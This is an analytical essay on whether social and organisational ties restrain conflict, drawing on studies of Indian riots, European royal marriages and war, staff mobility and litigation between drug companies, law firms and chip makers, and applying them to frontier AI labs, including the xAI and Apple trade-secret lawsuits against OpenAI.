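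Many people in Calicut had a livelihood to protect. Eleven of the 26 trade associations registered with the local federation shared their top posts between religious communities. One rice dealer said that Muslim businessmen sometimes owed him and his colleagues the equivalent of $30,000 or more, with no document that a court would enforce. The local leader of the Hindu nationalist party, the BJP, admitted to Varshney that hostility between Hindus and Muslims would win it votes. He still thought it unwise to start trouble, because people might blame the party for ending the city's peace.

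Group size is another reason why organisations matter. A group of N people needs N(N−1)/2 links for everyone to know everyone else, which is 45 links for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. City residents, unlike villagers, cannot know most of their neighbours, so they rely on associations whose officers can speak to each other on behalf of many members.

An organisation within one community can make conflict worse. Aligarh also had neighbourhood peace committees, but they often consisted of only Hindus or only Muslims. Staying up at night, collecting weapons and hearing rumours that nobody present could disprove made their members more afraid of the other side.

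### Does peace come first?

Peace may produce ties, rather than the other way round. People in Calicut may have joined mixed associations because the city had never had a riot, while riots in Aligarh may have destroyed its mixed associations. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

Varshney uses the case of Surat, a city in western India, to explain when ties between Hindus and Muslims restrain violence. Surat had been peaceful for nearly 70 years when a mob demolished the Ayodhya mosque in December 1992. In the riot that followed, all 192 deaths occurred in the city's shantytowns, where migrants worked very long hours and had few organisations in common. In the old city, Hindu and Muslim business owners already belonged to the same associations, and they set up neighbourhood watches and checked rumours. There was looting and arson there, but nobody died.

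The ties in the old city existed before the riot, so the riot can't have caused the difference between the two areas. But the shantytowns were also poorer and had more newcomers, either of which might explain part of the violence.

Varshney accepts that the objection partly holds over a longer period. Many of India's mixed organisations date from Mahatma Gandhi's mass movement of the 1920s to 1940s. His followers found these organisations easier to build in towns where local politics did not already set Hindus against Muslims. Earlier good relations therefore helped to create the ties that later kept the peace. Varshney also limits his claim to riots, and thinks that a government determined to organise a massacre could overcome such ties.

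Royal families allow a better test because death can break a tie that both sides wanted to keep. *A Network of Thrones* (Benzell and Cooke, 2018) combined the family trees of European royalty with a record of wars between Christian monarchies from 1495 to 1918. For each pair of rulers, the study found the shortest chain of living parents, children, siblings and spouses. If one ruler's daughter is married to another's son, the chain takes three steps, from the first ruler to the daughter, to her husband, and to his father. The study measured closeness as one divided by the number of steps, which is one third in this case, and counted it as zero for rulers with no connection.

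An initial analysis found no consistent relationship between war and the closeness of ruling families. But rulers often arranged marriages to end a war or prevent one, so the families most likely to fight had the strongest reason to marry. This selection effect could hide the benefit of a marriage.

Benzell and Cooke therefore looked at what happened after someone on the shortest chain died. They found 274 such people and excluded 12 who were assassinated, executed or, in one case, killed by a cannonball, because war or politics might have caused those deaths. They then compared each pair of countries with its own usual level of war and allowed for changes that affected all of Europe in a given year.

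A typical death had about the same effect as lengthening the chain of family ties between two rulers from four steps to five. It raised the chance that their countries were at war in a given year by about 1.65 percentage points, compared with an average of 4 percent. New wars became more likely, and existing wars lasted longer. The estimated effect of losing a full unit of closeness is 27.5 percentage points. Two rulers connected only by their children's marriage have a third of a unit, so losing that tie would raise the chance of war by 9.2 points. The American Economic Association's *Family ties* (2021), a summary of the published version, gives 9.5.

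A death might lead to war for other reasons, such as a struggle over who should inherit the throne. To check this, Benzell and Cooke looked at the deaths of rulers' close relatives, including many who did not link the two families, and found no similar rise in war. When they used only the deaths of people who were not rulers, the estimated effect fell by almost half but remained statistically significant. They also generated 10,000 sets of random deaths, and none produced an effect as strong as that of the real deaths.

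War was already somewhat more common just before the deaths, which is harder to explain if the deaths caused the wars. Benzell and Cooke suggest that a dying relative may already have been too ill to mediate, or that historians dated some wars from earlier skirmishes. Both explanations are plausible, but Benzell and Cooke did not test them directly.

The study also does not show that creating a new tie brings peace. Benzell and Cooke tried to test this with pairs of rulers where one had a firstborn son and the other a firstborn daughter, since those children might marry, but too few did to give a clear answer. This gap matters to anyone who proposes to calm two rivals by exchanging people between them.

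Family ties also spread some wars. In 1619 Bohemian nobles who had rebelled against the Habsburgs chose Frederick V of the Palatinate as their king. He was related by blood or marriage to the rulers of England, Denmark, Brandenburg and the Netherlands, and all of them eventually joined what became the Thirty Years' War. In the 1910s, more than 95 percent of pairs of monarchs were connected through living relatives. The German emperor and the Russian tsar sent each other telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky" in the last days before the First World War, but failed to stop it.

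### What a tie needs

These cases suggest that a tie is more likely to restrain a group if the tie lasts and reaches the group's decision-makers, if the group would lose something by breaking it, and if the other side has a similar tie. The evidence differs for each condition.

After a royal death, the risk of war stayed higher for about eight years, roughly the time families needed to restore most of their former closeness. The duration of a tie matters because a tie that depends on one person can disappear before anyone has prepared a replacement.

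Influence over decisions is harder to measure. Benzell and Cooke found a weaker effect after 1800, when monarchs shared more power with parliaments and ministers, but their estimates are too imprecise to be sure the effect fell. Similarly, in the council example, a relative who has no vote and no means to influence one cannot stop a raid.

The best evidence on what people lose when ties break comes from the Indian cities. A trader in Calicut who was owed money by someone of the other religion could lose it in a riot. Neighbours in Aligarh would lose each other's company, but that was not enough to keep them together once the streets became dangerous. The Nuer had even more to lose, because a feud could close the route to water.

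None of the studies compares one-way with two-way ties, so the last condition depends mostly on reasoning. If only one village has people who argue for restraint, the other can still attack it. The restrained village may then conclude that its peacemakers were naive and ignore them next time.

### An employee who changes firms

A Nuer woman who marries into another village is still her father's daughter, and her brothers still have duties to her children. An employee who resigns usually has no comparable place in the old firm. It stops paying her and asking her opinion, while the new firm can promote or dismiss her. She has left one membership for another, so the theory gives little reason to expect that she will restrain either firm, however many friends she keeps. (What companies actually do after they exchange staff is a separate question, for which there is direct evidence.)

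Most people who change firms also don't meet the other conditions. Friendships with former colleagues may last, but they fade if nobody has a reason to maintain them, and they become less useful as the colleagues change jobs too. An engineer rarely has a say in whether the new employer sues the old one. Much of the movement between labs is one-way. Owning shares is the main way someone can still belong to a former employer, but they can end this tie by selling.

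A person on secondment resembles the Nuer man who lives in another village but still belongs to his father's group. He works beside the host's staff, has an employer to return to, and may lose the posting if the two organisations quarrel. But the tie is short, and a junior person can do little more than pass on a warning. Two rivals that exchanged senior people for several years would come closer to meeting the conditions, because each would have someone inside the other with enough standing to be heard.

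A joint appointment can last much longer. A professor who also works for a company draws two salaries and could lose one if relations between the university and the company broke down. But Kruger would expect colleagues to distrust people with two memberships. A company worried about leaks can keep a professor or secondee away from its plans and senior meetings, which protects its secrets but also excludes that person from discussions where they might have argued against a fight.

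## Do companies that exchange staff cooperate more or fight harder?

Few people who change jobs keep enough influence over their old employer to restrain it. But two companies may still treat each other differently after people move between them, and researchers have measured this in several industries. Drug companies became more likely to start joint research with a competitor after hiring its scientists. In patent lawsuits, opposing lawyers who had once worked on the same side usually settled sooner, but they fought longer if their clients were old enemies or close competitors.

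### Alliances between drug companies

Wagner and Goossen (2018), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, followed inventors who moved among 42 large drug companies between 1990 and 2005. When a company had hired inventors from a competitor, the two were more likely to form a technology alliance in the following years. The press release in HR Dive's *Losing innovative employees to competitors can benefit companies* (2019) gives different figures for the study, with 55 companies and 130,000 scientists tracked.

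Companies considering an alliance cannot inspect each other's laboratories, and during negotiations each reveals only gradually what it knows. They may also interpret the same facts differently. One company might see a drug's side effect as a nuisance, while the other sees it as a reason to abandon the drug. Someone who has worked at both can tell the new employer what the old one does well and explain why its managers think as they do.

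The results fit this explanation. Hiring was more strongly linked to alliances when the inventors knew more about their old company's technology, and less strongly when the hiring company already knew that technology well. The link was clear for alliances to develop something new but not for licensing, where one company pays for an existing invention and there is less to misunderstand.

According to ESMT Berlin's *How mobility of R&D workers opens new avenues*, companies were up to twice as likely to form an alliance when the scientists who moved were highly productive as when they were less productive. ESMT Berlin reports in another summary that the likelihood rose by a further 20 percent if the person who moved had shared patents with five more colleagues at the old company. Both figures are relative, so a 20 percent increase would raise a 2 percent chance of forming an alliance in a given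 year to 2.4 percent.

Selection could explain some of this. Two companies that decide to work on the same disease may hire each other's scientists and form an alliance for that reason alone. Wagner and Goossen tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, meaning an outside influence on hiring that should have no other connection to alliances. The results held, but they depend on that assumption. Allied companies can also still fight, for example by developing one drug together while disputing the patent on another.

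### What the old employer learns

*Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) found that after employees left a semiconductor company, the company became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that had hired them. Knowledge therefore seems to flow back to the old employer as well as out of it, perhaps because former colleagues keep talking or because the company pays more attention to their new employers.

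The effect was strong between companies far apart and weaker between neighbours, whose engineers had other ways to hear about each other's work. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so staff who move between them may open fewer new channels of communication than staff who move between either company and Google DeepMind in London.

Whether this kind of learning makes companies friendlier is less clear. Uribe, Sytch and Kim, whose research on lawyers appears below, also counted patent citations between companies, but used them as a sign of how closely the companies competed. A company that learns from its former staff's new employer may start working on the same technology and so have more to fight about.

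### Clients and competitors

How a departure affects a company also depends on where the employee goes. A lawyer who leaves a law firm to join one of its clients, such as a bank, may send work back to the firm, but one who joins a rival firm may take the bank's business along. Somaya, Williamson and Lorinkova drew this distinction in 2008, treating departures to clients as potentially helpful to the company and departures to competitors as likely to harm it.

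*Will We Ever Meet Again?*, which summarises a large body of research, reports that managers who move from one professional service firm to another usually weaken the old firm's ties with its clients, because they take their knowledge of the clients with them. But *Jumping Ship or Merely Crossing the Aisle?*, based on 2,800 cases from four large New York law firms, describes departures that strengthened the firms' relations with clients, government bodies and even other large law firms. Competitors may therefore gain from some exchanges too, at least in a profession where they often refer work to each other or share a client.

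Most moves between frontier labs are to a competitor. A researcher who leaves a lab for a company that buys its models is more like a lawyer who leaves a firm for a bank that is its client, and could make that company a more loyal customer of the lab. But joining one client can offend the others, as may have happened when Scale AI's head went to Meta.

### Why companies tend to be partners or opponents

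Structural balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in the 1940s, deals with people who have both friendly and hostile relationships. Heider thought some combinations of these relationships are uncomfortable and so tend not to last. If two of a person's friends hate each other, for instance, the person will feel pressure to reconcile them or choose between them.

Later researchers expressed the theory mathematically. Each friendly relationship counts as +1 and each hostile one as −1, and a triangle is balanced if the product of its three relationships is +1. Two friends with a common enemy are balanced, since (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1, and so are three mutual friends. Two enemies with a common friend are unbalanced, since (+1)(+1)(−1) = −1, and so are three mutual enemies. A pair is balanced if its relationships are all friendly or all hostile, so two companies that run a joint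 project while suing each other should eventually end either the project or the lawsuit.

In *Friends and Foes*, Sytch and Tatarynowicz give several reasons why companies might behave this way. A lawsuit would endanger the income from a partnership, and executives who already work together can settle a quarrel privately. Once a lawsuit begins, lawyers discourage the two sides from talking openly, and the executives may come to dislike each other. For example, the medical companies Abbott and Baxter had fought several patent cases when US regulators began to require hepatitis tests on donated blood. Baxter could have combined its blood bags with Abbott's tests, but its chief executive did not want to pay Abbott anything, so Baxter bought another testing company at a price it later admitted was too high.

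To test the theory more widely, Sytch and Tatarynowicz collected data on the partnerships, patent lawsuits and antitrust lawsuits of about 2,200 drug and biotechnology companies from 1996 to 2006. They estimated how a pair's existing relationships changed its chance of forming a new one the next year. A one-standard-deviation increase in current partnerships raised the chance of another partnership by 27.1 percent and lowered the chance of a lawsuit by 13.9 percent. The same increase in current lawsuits raised the chance of another lawsuit by 14.9 percent and lowered the chance of a partnership by 10.5 percent. New relationships of either kind were rare, fewer than two a year for every 1,000 pairs, so these percentages are changes to a very small chance.

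The results for triangles only partly supported the theory. The table shows how a third company, C, changed the chance that companies A and B would form a new relationship. Each figure is for a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of such third companies.

| How A and B are related to C | Chance of a new partnership between A and B | Chance of a new lawsuit between A and B |
|---|---|---|
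| Both are partners of C | No clear effect | 16.3% lower |
| Both are in lawsuits with C | No clear effect | 15.8% lower |
| One is C's partner and the other is in a lawsuit with C | 9.8% lower | No clear effect |

Companies avoided the unbalanced triangles but did not seek out the balanced ones. Two companies that were both suing C were less likely to sue each other, but no more likely to become partners. That reduction in lawsuits is less certain than the others, because it did not appear when Sytch and Tatarynowicz compared the real network with 1,000 random ones. If AI labs behave the same way, sharing a partner, such as a chip supplier, might make them less likely to sue each other but no more likely to work together.

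Sytch and Tatarynowicz measured which new relationships began, not whether mixed pairs settled into one state or the other. They assumed that each partnership lasted five years because companies rarely announce when one ends. They found that a pair with one kind of relationship tends to add more of the same and avoid the other kind. The tendency to repeat was weaker for larger companies, perhaps because different departments handle partnerships and lawsuits. That may apply to Google or Meta more than to a lab with one main product.

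These findings can be combined with Wagner and Goossen's because both come from the drug industry. A scientist's move makes an alliance more likely, and an alliance makes a lawsuit less likely, so staff exchange might reduce lawsuits indirectly. Neither study tested the whole sequence. If the old employer instead responds to a departure by suing over stolen secrets, balance theory predicts fewer partnerships and more lawsuits afterwards, so what two companies first do after someone moves could influence their relations for years.

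### Lawyers who have to prove their loyalty

In *When Friends Become Foes*, Uribe, Sytch and Kim (2019) studied how old ties can make conflict worse. They examined 4,913 US lawsuits over patents, trademarks and copyrights, filed between 2000 and 2015 and involving 11,206 companies and 21,757 outside lawyers. Two lawyers from different firms may defend the same side in one case, then oppose each other in the next on behalf of different clients. For each lawsuit, the researchers calculated the share of opposing pairs of lawyers who had previously been on the same side, then checked whether the case went to trial and how long it lasted.

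More than 50 interviews, mostly with practising lawyers, gave reasons to expect either more cooperation or harder fighting. One litigator preferred to face a familiar and trusted opponent because they could probably settle before trial. But an in-house lawyer choosing a company's outside lawyers might not want anyone who was afraid of damaging a relationship with the other side.

Both turned out to be right, depending on whether the clients had sued each other before. When they hadn't, the estimated chance of a trial was 19 percent if none of the opposing lawyers had worked together and about 5 percent if almost all of them had. When the clients had sued each other before, the chance rose to about 27 percent if all the lawyers had worked together. Those ties also added about 30 months to cases that would otherwise usually have ended within three years.

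These comparisons are extreme, because only 34 cases involved lawyers who all shared a history. When a fifth of the pairs of opposing lawyers had worked together, the chance of a trial was 14 percent if none of the clients had earlier lawsuits and 18 percent if all of them had. The raw figures are weaker evidence still. Among clients who competed or had a history of lawsuits, 26 percent of cases went to trial when some of the lawyers had worked together and 23 percent when none had. With 770 and 1,251 cases in the two groups, that gap could be chance, so the finding depends on the statistical models, which adjust for the court, the year and the complexity of the case.

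Uribe and colleagues attribute the pattern to the pressure on lawyers to prove their loyalty. A client in a bitter dispute may suspect a lawyer who has a friend on the other side, and being difficult with that friend is a more convincing response than working longer hours. To measure how difficult lawyers were, the researchers counted how often court records mentioned agreements on routine matters, such as extra time to file a document. Lawyers with a shared history made fewer of these agreements when their clients competed or had fought before.

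Agreements were also rarer in the 264 cases where a company's own lawyers took part in court and could see how its outside lawyers behaved. Uribe and colleagues found no sign that defendants chose lawyers for their connections. The pattern also held for junior lawyers, whom the law firm usually assigns to a case without asking the client.

But for clients who had sued each other before, refusals to agree on routine matters explained only 16 percent of the effect on trials and 4 percent of the effect on length. The lawyers may have been uncooperative in ways that court records don't show, such as rejecting reasonable offers in private, or something other than loyalty may explain much of the effect. Nobody measured how loyal the lawyers felt or how loyal their clients thought they were.

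When a case ended between companies with a history of lawsuits, those whose lawyers had worked with the opposing lawyers lost an average of more than $120 million in market value. Companies that competed but had no such history showed no clear loss. A loss this large would be surprising if the lawyers had only been pretending to be hostile while quietly negotiating a good settlement.

### When friends stop competing

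Good relations between rivals can also come at customers' expense. Paul Ingram and Peter Roberts studied friendships among hotel managers in Sydney. Uribe and colleagues cite their study as part of the evidence that ties between managers of competing companies can help the companies survive and charge higher prices.

Guests might suffer when the managers of competing hotels trust each other. In an invented example, two hotels with 100 rooms each share 160 guests, each willing to pay up to $200 a night. If both hotels charge $200, each rents 80 rooms and takes in $16,000. If one drops its price to $180, it fills all its rooms and takes in $18,000, while the other has 60 guests and takes in $12,000. If the other hotel matches the lower price, each takes in $14,400. Managers who trust each other can both stay at $200, and their guests together pay $3,200 more each night than if both hotels charged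 $180.

Friendship between managers might also raise income without harming anyone, for example if a full hotel sends guests to a friend's hotel instead of turning them away. Higher prices alone don't prove collusion. But a price cut is competition in Simmel's sense, not conflict, so if friendship ends the price cutting, guests lose the lower prices.

Managers' friendships can also limit their employees' job options. In *Do Managers’ Affiliation Ties Have a Negative Relationship with Subordinates’ Interfirm Mobility?*, Carnahan, Rabier and Uribe (2022) studied hiring between departments of large US law firms that practised the same kind of law. A department hired fewer lawyers from a rival when the leaders of both had attended the same law school at the same time. The reduction was greater for senior lawyers and came mainly from leaders who had been in the same class.

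The most useful evidence comes from changes of leader, because people who went to the same school may differ in many ways from people who didn't. When a new appointment put two former schoolmates in charge of rival departments, hiring between the departments immediately fell sharply. The departments were the same as before, so lasting differences between them can't explain the fall.

Under the definition of conflict used here, less poaching of a rival's staff would count as de-escalation. But Carnahan and colleagues warn that the leaders' ties may leave their staff with fewer jobs to choose from. They could not rule out that the lawyers preferred not to apply to a friend of their boss. The pattern could also arise without a no-poach agreement, in which employers promise not to hire each other's staff, because a leader may feel awkward about recruiting from an old classmate's firm.

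This result also makes it harder to judge relations between labs by how many people move between them. If friendly leaders hire less from each other, little movement between two labs might mean that their leaders get on well, but it might equally mean that the labs pay the same or that both have made it hard to leave.

If managers at two AI labs trusted each other, they could harm the public by keeping prices high or wages low, in the same way as hotels and law firms. But they could also protect the public by agreeing not to shorten their safety tests in order to release a model first.

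### Why the results differ

A drug company that hires a chemist mostly wants what the chemist knows, and has little reason to demand hostility towards the old employer. A company in a lawsuit pays its litigator to oppose the other side, and can see in the court record how often the litigator gave way. Uribe and colleagues expect similar doubts about the loyalty of an executive or athlete hired from a rival. Most AI researchers are probably like the chemist, while a lab's chief lawyer, or a senior manager who speaks for it in public, is more like the litigator.

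In a further analysis, Uribe and colleagues found that lawyers were much more likely to be uncooperative if they were still working together on another case. Collaborations that had ended made no significant difference. This weakens the case for using secondments or joint posts to calm rivals, because people who belong to two organisations at once may be under the most pressure to show which side they are on.

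Open conflict seems to do more damage than competition alone. The drug companies Wagner and Goossen studied were competitors, yet many formed alliances. Among the lawyers' clients, a shared history led to longer cases and more trials when the clients were competitors, but only clients who had already sued each other clearly lost market value. Exchanging staff may therefore be more likely to calm two companies before their first lawsuit than after it.

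Possible gains from cooperation help to explain the alliances, since neither company could easily develop the same drug alone, but they don't explain the lawyers' behaviour. By 2015, the median legal cost of a large patent dispute was above $5 million, so both clients usually had something to gain from an early settlement, and lawyers who were former colleagues should have been good at finding one. They did find one when the clients were not hostile. When the clients were hostile, former colleagues would have looked more disloyal than other lawyers if they had settled.

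### How closely these companies resemble AI labs

| Setting | What resembles AI labs | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | Research is expensive, and much of the scientists' skill is hard to write down | Patents protect the product, and alliances between competitors are common |
| Chip makers | Engineers can move between competitors and stay in touch with old colleagues | Patents leave a public record of what companies learn from each other |
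| Opposing lawyers | Specialists who know each other work for rival companies | They had not changed employer, and their clients paid them to oppose each other |
| Law departments | Leaders who studied together compete for senior staff | Senior lawyers may bring their clients with them |
| Hotels | Managers know their rivals and watch what they do | They have few technical secrets to lose |

The study of drug companies is the closest match for lab researchers because it follows scientists who actually changed employers. But drug companies often have different molecules or skills to combine, while frontier labs mostly build the same kind of general-purpose model. Labs therefore have less reason to develop a product together, and a researcher who could explain one lab to another might have no negotiation to help with. Such a researcher is more likely to help with joint safety work, since a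 lab can share a test without giving away the model it sells.

Wagner and Goossen also had far more companies to study. Their 42 drug companies form 861 possible pairs, which they could follow for 16 years, while six frontier labs would form only 15. An average effect visible across hundreds of pairs could easily be missed among 15, where one founder's quarrel or one large investment might outweigh everything ordinary employees do.

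The lawyers are a closer match for people who represent a lab in a dispute, but professional rules protected their clients in a way that labs can't rely on. A US lawyer generally may not take a case against a former client if it would harm that client's interests. The lawyers in the study had therefore worked beside their opponents, but had not taken a client's secrets to the other side. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic joins a direct rival and may know things OpenAI wants to keep secret from it. The old lab's anger and the new lab's wish for proof of loyalty could be stronger than anything Uribe and colleagues measured.

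## What knowledge leaves with a researcher, and how do labs try to keep it?

A researcher who changes labs may take documents, but much of what makes them worth hiring is in their head. Labs try to keep this knowledge through contracts, lawsuits and secrecy, any of which can turn an ordinary resignation into a dispute. How well these methods work depends partly on the kind of knowledge the researcher has.

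### Four kinds of knowledge

In US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out. Its owner must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, argues that the weights of a frontier model (the numbers it learns in training) and the methods used to train it easily meet this definition. A person's general skill doesn't count as a trade secret, because courts let people earn a living from what they are good at.

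| Knowledge | Example | Can the old lab claim it as a trade secret? | What might prove that a rival used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Source code, weights, test results | Yes, if the lab kept them secret | Download records, copies on a laptop |
| Memorised facts | The mix of data in a training run | Often, if the lab can say exactly what the secret is | Messages, or slides from a job interview |
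| Practical skill | Sensing early that a training run is going wrong | Generally not | Usually nothing |
| Knowledge of what failed | A promising method that wasted six months | Sometimes | Very little, because the rival simply skips the experiment |

Knowing what failed can be worth almost as much as knowing what works. Suppose ten methods might fix a fault in a model, only one works, and each costs $2 million to test. A lab that tries them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average, at a cost of $11 million. If a new hire tells the lab which six failed elsewhere, without saying which one works, the lab has four left to try and needs 2.5 tests on average, at a cost of $5 million, which saves it $6 million.

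The old lab would struggle to prove this happened. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* compares AI with ordinary cases, in which an employee takes a customer list and the new employer starts calling the customers. A finished model shows no comparable sign that one stolen file or method influenced its training.

### What companies learn by hiring

Companies can gain technical knowledge by recruiting people who acquired it elsewhere, which economists call learning by hiring. They often study it through patents, which name their inventors and cite the earlier patents they build on. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) traced the careers of engineers who held important semiconductor patents. In some regions, especially Silicon Valley, later patents cited local inventions unusually often. These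 were regions where engineers moved between local companies, which suggests that they took their knowledge with them.

Inventors also tend to continue the same kind of work after they move. *More Stars Stay, but the Brightest Ones Still Leave* (Ganco, Ziedonis and Agarwal, 2013) compared the technical categories of semiconductor inventors' patents before and after the inventors changed employers. The average overlap was 43 percent, not far below the 53 percent for similar inventors who stayed.

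A company can hire an expert and learn little. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. It found that knowledge was more likely to transfer when the new employer relied less on its own past inventions, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the company's main technical areas. Companies with an established way of doing things seem to fit new people into it rather than change how they work.

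Frontier labs mostly meet these conditions poorly. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic joins a company that builds the same kind of model and has strong views about how to do it. But the patent studies can't show how much of the unpatented knowledge in the table moves with the researcher. Labs may learn more from each other's failures than from patentable inventions.

### Noncompete agreements

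The simplest way for a lab to keep knowledge from a rival is to stop the people who have it from working there. Noncompete agreements are meant to do this, but California does not enforce them against employees. Its rule dates from 1872, and many people credit it with some of Silicon Valley's success.

AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) argued that Silicon Valley succeeded mainly because of its engineers' sociable habits. She compared the Valley with Route 128, the highway around Boston where many computer companies had their offices. The Boston companies were large, secretive and self-sufficient, and expected their staff to stay. In the Valley, engineers changed jobs often and discussed technical problems with friends at other companies, so ideas spread and new companies formed quickly. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, replied in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial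 Districts* (1999) that the law had made these habits possible. Massachusetts enforced noncompete agreements and California did not, so an engineer who left a Boston company for a competitor risked a lawsuit.

The main objection to the legal explanation is that California's rule covers every industry, but its effect seems to appear in only a few. According to Ganco and colleagues, a 2006 study by Fallick and others found that people changed jobs more often in California than in states that enforced noncompetes more strictly, but only in computer-related industries. The ban may let people move without giving them a reason to. Comparing two regions also can't separate the law's effect from the effects of everything else that differed between them, such as the kinds of computer their companies sold.

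Michigan provided a better test. In 1985 the state reformed its antitrust law and, apparently by accident, repealed its ban on noncompetes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared the change in how often Michigan's inventors changed employers with the change in states that still refused to enforce noncompetes. For example, if moves had fallen from 10 to 8 per 100 inventors in Michigan but risen from 10 to 11 in those states, this method would put the law's effect at three fewer moves per 100 inventors.

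They found that inventors in Michigan did become less likely to change employers, especially those whose skills were specific to their employer and those who worked in a narrow field. Specialists in training frontier models also work in a narrow field, and only a few companies can use everything they know, so a noncompete would probably limit them more than most engineers.

Ganco and colleagues also estimated the effect of noncompetes, using an index that scores each state's enforcement from zero to nine, with California at zero. A one-point increase was associated with an 11.3 percent fall in an inventor's yearly chance of moving. For every 100 inventors who would otherwise have left, about 89 still would. But the score changed in only three states (Texas, Florida and Louisiana) during the years studied, which weakens the estimate.

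DeepMind uses noncompetes that pay some departing staff to wait before joining a competitor. British courts will enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the longest wait, a year, applied to some senior researchers. Google said it used noncompetes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, said DeepMind staff had contacted him in despair about how to escape their noncompetes, and he advised researchers not to sign them.

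A year's wait before joining a rival can make a researcher's memorised facts about a model out of date, but it has less effect on their practical skill. The delay may also harm the researcher's relationship with DeepMind more than it harms the rival, because the researcher spends the year with a grievance while the rival only has to wait.

### xAI against its engineer and OpenAI

Labs in California can't use noncompetes, so some have sued instead. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies increasingly bring trade-secret cases against rivals and former staff, partly because other intellectual-property law gives AI little protection. Elon Musk's xAI has brought both kinds of case.

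xAI first sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had joined in February 2024 after a doctorate at Stanford. Keegan reports in *Musk's xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets* that Li sold $7 million of shares back to xAI in late July 2025. The company alleges that he copied its files on 25 July, the day he completed his second sale, shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Mondaq's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* reports that a court granted a temporary restraining order against Li and found that xAI was likely to succeed. The order was an early judgement on limited evidence. Li denies wrongdoing, and the case against him was still open in June 2026.

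In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to obtain secrets about Grok, xAI's chatbot. OpenAI answered that the employees "have every right to go where they choose" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Trade-Secret Suit From xAI*, 2025). Its lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI was relying on the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which California does not recognise. Under this doctrine, a court can restrict someone's new job, much as a noncompete would, because they could hardly do it without using their old employer's secrets.

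Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. The complaint pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but Lin found no misconduct by OpenAI in that, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She also said xAI had not alleged any facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to take secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, said xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets.

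xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims, but did not get them, and filed a new complaint in March (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) gives the history). This version concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted to know how it had built Grok 4, released that July, because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results.

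On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case again, this time without letting xAI amend its complaint. According to Business Standard's *US court rejects Musk's xAI suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*, she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and that if this alone implied theft, any employer might be liable for holding an interview. She also found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed anything confidential. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports that Lin found the complaint described, at most, the passive receipt of information, which does not break federal trade secret law.

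xAI has appealed. Its opening brief, summarised in MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026), says the decision sets an impossible standard and shows dishonest companies how to escape liability. There is something to this complaint, because the best evidence of what OpenAI received would be inside OpenAI, and a company usually can't demand such documents until its case survives a motion to dismiss. But a weaker standard would let any lab that lost several people to a rival search the rival's files.

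In the latest ruling, on 30 September, Lin refused OpenAI's request to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that she thought xAI's claims fell short but were not "objectively specious". A lab can therefore lose this kind of case twice and still pay only its own lawyers, which makes it cheaper to threaten the next rival with a lawsuit.

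### Apple against OpenAI

Apple's case against OpenAI has gone further than xAI's, because Apple alleges that specific people took specific files and parts. Apple sued on 10 July 2026, and one defendant is Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he told Apple employees interviewing at OpenAI to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. It also accuses Chang Liu, an engineer, of keeping his Apple laptop after he left and using it to download confidential documents. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations.

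In October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple the interview guides, scripts and technical presentations it used to recruit former Apple employees. He refused to give Apple early access to OpenAI's research on subjects such as batteries and metal finishes, but Apple may make narrower requests, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026).

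At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues and to collect copies of the data on 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*.

The same day, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said that an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI, then returned, had sent more than 100 confidential files to his personal accounts and presented OpenAI's plans to Apple executives. He had stayed at OpenAI for only six months, and the company now suspects that he joined to take the files, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Here, movement in both directions led to lawsuits, though it might have given each company a friendly contact at the other.

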